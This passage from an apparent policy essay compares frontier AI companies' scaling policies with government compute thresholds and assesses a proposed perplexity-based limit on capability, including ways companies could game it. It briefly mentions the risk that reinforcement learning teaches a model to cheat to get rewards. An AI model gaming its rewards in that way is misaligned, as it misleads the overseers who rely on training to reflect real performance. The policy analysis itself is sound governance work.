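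Anthropic says it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that compliance was easy, but decided that this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". With easier definitions, it might have formally kept its promise to pause and never needed the rewrite of February 2026. A reader who counts revisions would then think better of Anthropic's judgment, even though its models would be no safer.

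The three companies can be compared more fairly on how much they let effective compute grow between tests, because all of them published a figure. Google gave up its sixfold interval after nine months, and OpenAI gave up its doubling rule after sixteen. Anthropic, which has made the most admissions, has the most durable rule of the three, having kept its fourfold trigger through the first major rewrite of its policy.

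Looking only at revisions also leaves out the rules that caused no trouble. GovAI lists several that Anthropic has kept, including an executive who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside review of procedure. But these are weak evidence for the insider-knowledge claim, because a competent lawyer with no experience of training models could have drafted them.

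The record may also make the insiders' judgment look better than it is. Companies apply the rules for moderately dangerous models first, and those are the easiest to write. Anthropic withdrew or left open most of its requirements for the higher levels before any model reached them, and OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards when it first needed them, so nobody knows how well the missing rules would have worked.

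### Compute thresholds in American and European law

Governments wrote rules for the same models at about the same time. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure. California later used 10²⁶ in Senate Bill 53. The people who made these rules did not train frontier models, although Anthropic supported the Californian law.

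The thresholds are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it has used. Nobody has to find a model's best performance or decide what "significantly" means. President Trump revoked the entire executive order after 15 months, so the revocation doesn't show whether its threshold worked. The Californian figure is still in use. The European Commission can change its figure and can also designate a model that falls below it.

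The thresholds have become poor measures of danger. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models advanced the frontier, and some needed considerably less. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the disclosure doesn't rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

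Better algorithms are one reason. In Anthropic's example, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁶ operations using one twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

Another reason is reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4o. An addition that small is unlikely to push a model over a legal threshold, but it can change what the model can do, so Epoch AI warns that total training compute can understate a model's abilities.

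Caputo (2025), an outsider, warned in a January 2025 draft of *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Three months later, OpenAI dropped its rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute. Insiders and lawmakers had both relied on the scale of training, and OpenAI fixed its rule sooner than California did.

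The lawmakers also could not see how many capable models fell below the threshold, because companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would do Anthropic some harm but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which it expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently. If efficiency keeps tripling, that threshold will also need revising.

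This comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because a compute threshold is used for an easier task. It determines which developers have to report or assess their models, and a mistake there does less harm than a mistake about how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon. Still, outsiders wrote a rule that companies could follow, and it became less accurate partly because the outsiders lacked a number that insiders could have given them. This suggests that rule-writers need inside information, but it gives little reason to think that they must be insiders.

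Outsiders have also drafted a more demanding rule. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log what they use their chips for and publish audited totals. In their example, the share of computing used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. They list ways to cheat and concede that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. The scheme is still a proposal, so its faults in use are unknown, but the 2023 scaling policies offered no comparable estimate of their own error.

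### A new limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another fixed number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and no company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight days later two of OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

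To calculate perplexity, a researcher shows a model some text and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. (Real models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) Suppose the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each of the four words a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better for both measures. The loss is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

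overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

A company can compute this measure without guessing what an attacker might do, which is an advantage over most of the rules in the table. But it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, and a limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress.

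Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but wrote that it does not depend on reinforcement learning and has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports figures from the reply that show how much loss leaves out. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the benchmark index that METR used.

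| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It would also have given companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised this concern because reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems, such as the risk that a model learns to cheat to get rewards.

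It is unclear how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast over time as they did at the frontier of open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a strict limit could at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that the result would fully apply to them, because companies that could not improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

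The numerical example also shows how a company could cheat. If the better model gives a probability of 1/2 to three of the words but only 1/512 to the fourth, its perplexity rises from 2 to 8. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme version in which a model never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct words a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might hide a weakness better or change how it divides text into tokens.

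Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep finding better training methods that companies do not use while the limit holds, and that a company that later abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They still think the limit would do more good than harm, and would prefer to combine it with restrictions on the research itself.

The exchange is a small test of the claim about insiders' knowledge, and this time the insider who wrote the rule knew its main weaknesses. By Larsen and colleagues' account, Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies, is not tied to tests that would tell people what to do, omits progress outside pretraining and has no known minimum. Larsen and colleagues, who do not build frontier models, added that it could be gamed. They also described the build-up of unused progress two days before Kaplan raised a similar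 concern in the reply that Lorica reports. But outsiders depended on the companies for the figures. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own, and it did so four days later.

The hardest part of the proposal is determining where the danger begins, which is also the problem that made the sixfold buffer fail. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. OpenAI now expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A limit meant to come before them would have to stop companies between that range and 0.76, the loss at which OpenAI's model began its mathematical work, a difference of no more than about 8% in perplexity. The companies would also have to define the milestone that allows them to go further, and Pachocki has not said who would judge whether they had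 reached it.
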